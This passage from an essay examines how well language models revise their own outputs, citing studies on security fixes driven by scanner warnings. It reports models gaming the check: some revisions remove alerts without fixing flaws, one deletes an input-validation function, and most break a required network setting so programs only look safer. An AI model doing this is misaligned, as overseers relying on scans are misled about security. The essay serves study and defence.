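The experiments in *Constitutional AI* hardly test whether a model can detect problems in its own drafts, because the request told the model that the reply was harmful. The model still wrote inaccurate critiques, which is a bad sign for cases where it has to find the problem itself. Other experiments have found that models overlook mistakes in their own replies that they correct in a user's message, and that a review in a fresh session can still miss most planted errors. Security flaws are probably harder to notice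 than shoplifting tips, since nothing in the wording reveals them.

Lunghi and colleagues also gave models warnings from a scanner, so the models didn't have to find the flaw. The warnings helped most when the fix was small and local, such as using a safer function to read a file format. Even with the flaw identified, the two Qwen models often broke the program when the fix required restructuring it.

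**Side effects.** This premise fails most clearly. With Self-Refine, the larger Qwen model's share of working programs fell by 24.6 percentage points, while its share of secure programs rose by only 13.3. In another test by Lunghi and colleagues, the scanner flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though they were told to put the task first. This made the servers unreachable, so the programs seemed safer only because they had stopped working. Similarly, deleting the opening sentence of the sunlight draft removed both the false claim and the answer.

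A revision can remove the sign of a flaw without fixing the flaw. On the 73 Python tasks, giving DeepSeek scanner warnings as it wrote raised the share of its programs that worked and triggered no alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and were secure rose much less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. Some of the original alerts were false alarms, so hidden flaws explain only part of the difference, but anyone who judged the revisions by the scanner would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

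The deletion of a safeguard can also go unnoticed. In Chen and colleagues' study, a model asked to simplify some code removed the function that checked user input. The scanner didn't flag the change because it detects known dangerous patterns, and removing the function introduced none.

The same problem can affect prose. A revision that drops citations makes false claims harder to check, and Wen and colleagues found that training for approval can make wrong answers more persuasive. These problems can arise without intent to deceive if the process favours text that raises fewer objections.

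### When rewording is a full repair

A defender of self-revision can reply that these premises are too strict when the harm is in the wording. If a reply insults someone, a polite version with the same information fixes the problem completely, even though writing researchers would call this a surface change.

Removing dangerous advice is slightly different because it changes the meaning. But it is still easy, since the reviser can replace shoplifting tips with almost any refusal. Correcting the sunlight draft is harder because only one travel time is right, and the reviser has to know it or work it out.

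This difference affects the recovery rate, which depends partly on how many undetected flaws disappear in rewriting. Rewriting can remove a large share of undetected harmful wording, because making a reply more polite and cautious overall fixes many specific problems. That would explain how inaccurate critiques led to harmless revisions. Rewriting almost never fixes an undetected false number or missing security check, and a smoother draft may only make the flaw harder to notice.

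This reply seems right, and it limits how much Liu and colleagues' findings matter. If the only concern is that a reader would see an insult, then once the insult is gone, it matters little whether the model's hidden states changed. The findings matter more to someone who wants to infer from one clean output that the model will behave well elsewhere.

But the harm in many replies goes beyond their wording. Courteous medical advice can recommend a fatal dose, and a recommendation about a job applicant can rely on a stereotype without using any offensive words. A revision that removed only the rude wording would leave the dangerous content in place and might make readers trust it more.

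### Practical checks

A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the first draft and checking whether the second has lost anything important, such as warnings, sources or security checks. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* supports this approach. It describes a system that identifies the parts of a program that protect it and rejects revisions that remove them. With GPT-5-Nano, 2.1% of programs gained flaws of a kind the scanner misses, compared with 12.5% when the model revised without safeguards. Another model counted those flaws. The system also ran tests and limited the size of each edit, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparison alone.

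It also helps to let the reviser make no changes. When Anthropic had Claude rewrite documents for training, the prompt allowed it to copy a document unchanged if the document was already good. A separate step then scored the results and filtered out poor documents.

Verification should come from outside the model where possible. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a survey that found self-correction works mainly with reliable external feedback. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave five models a scanner's findings on their own programs and let them revise three times. The average share of programs that passed the scan rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with over two-thirds of the gain in the first round. Datta and colleagues suggest one round by default, with more only for programs that still fail.

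That study used the same scanner for feedback and for grading, so some of the gain may come from revisions that removed an alert without fixing the flaw. An independent test, such as trying to break into the running program, guards against this. A scanner is also a poor substitute for such a test when it can't detect the flaws. On one set of tasks, Lunghi and colleagues' scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

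Finally, substance and style need separate scores. A single score can rise when a revision becomes more polite, even if it has lost useful information or kept a false claim. For prose, one reviewer could list and check the factual claims, warnings and instructions in each draft, while another rates tone and clarity. For code, the equivalent is to report the share of programs that work, the share that are secure, and the share that are both. These figures revealed damage to Qwen's programs that would have looked like a 13-point gain from the security score alone.
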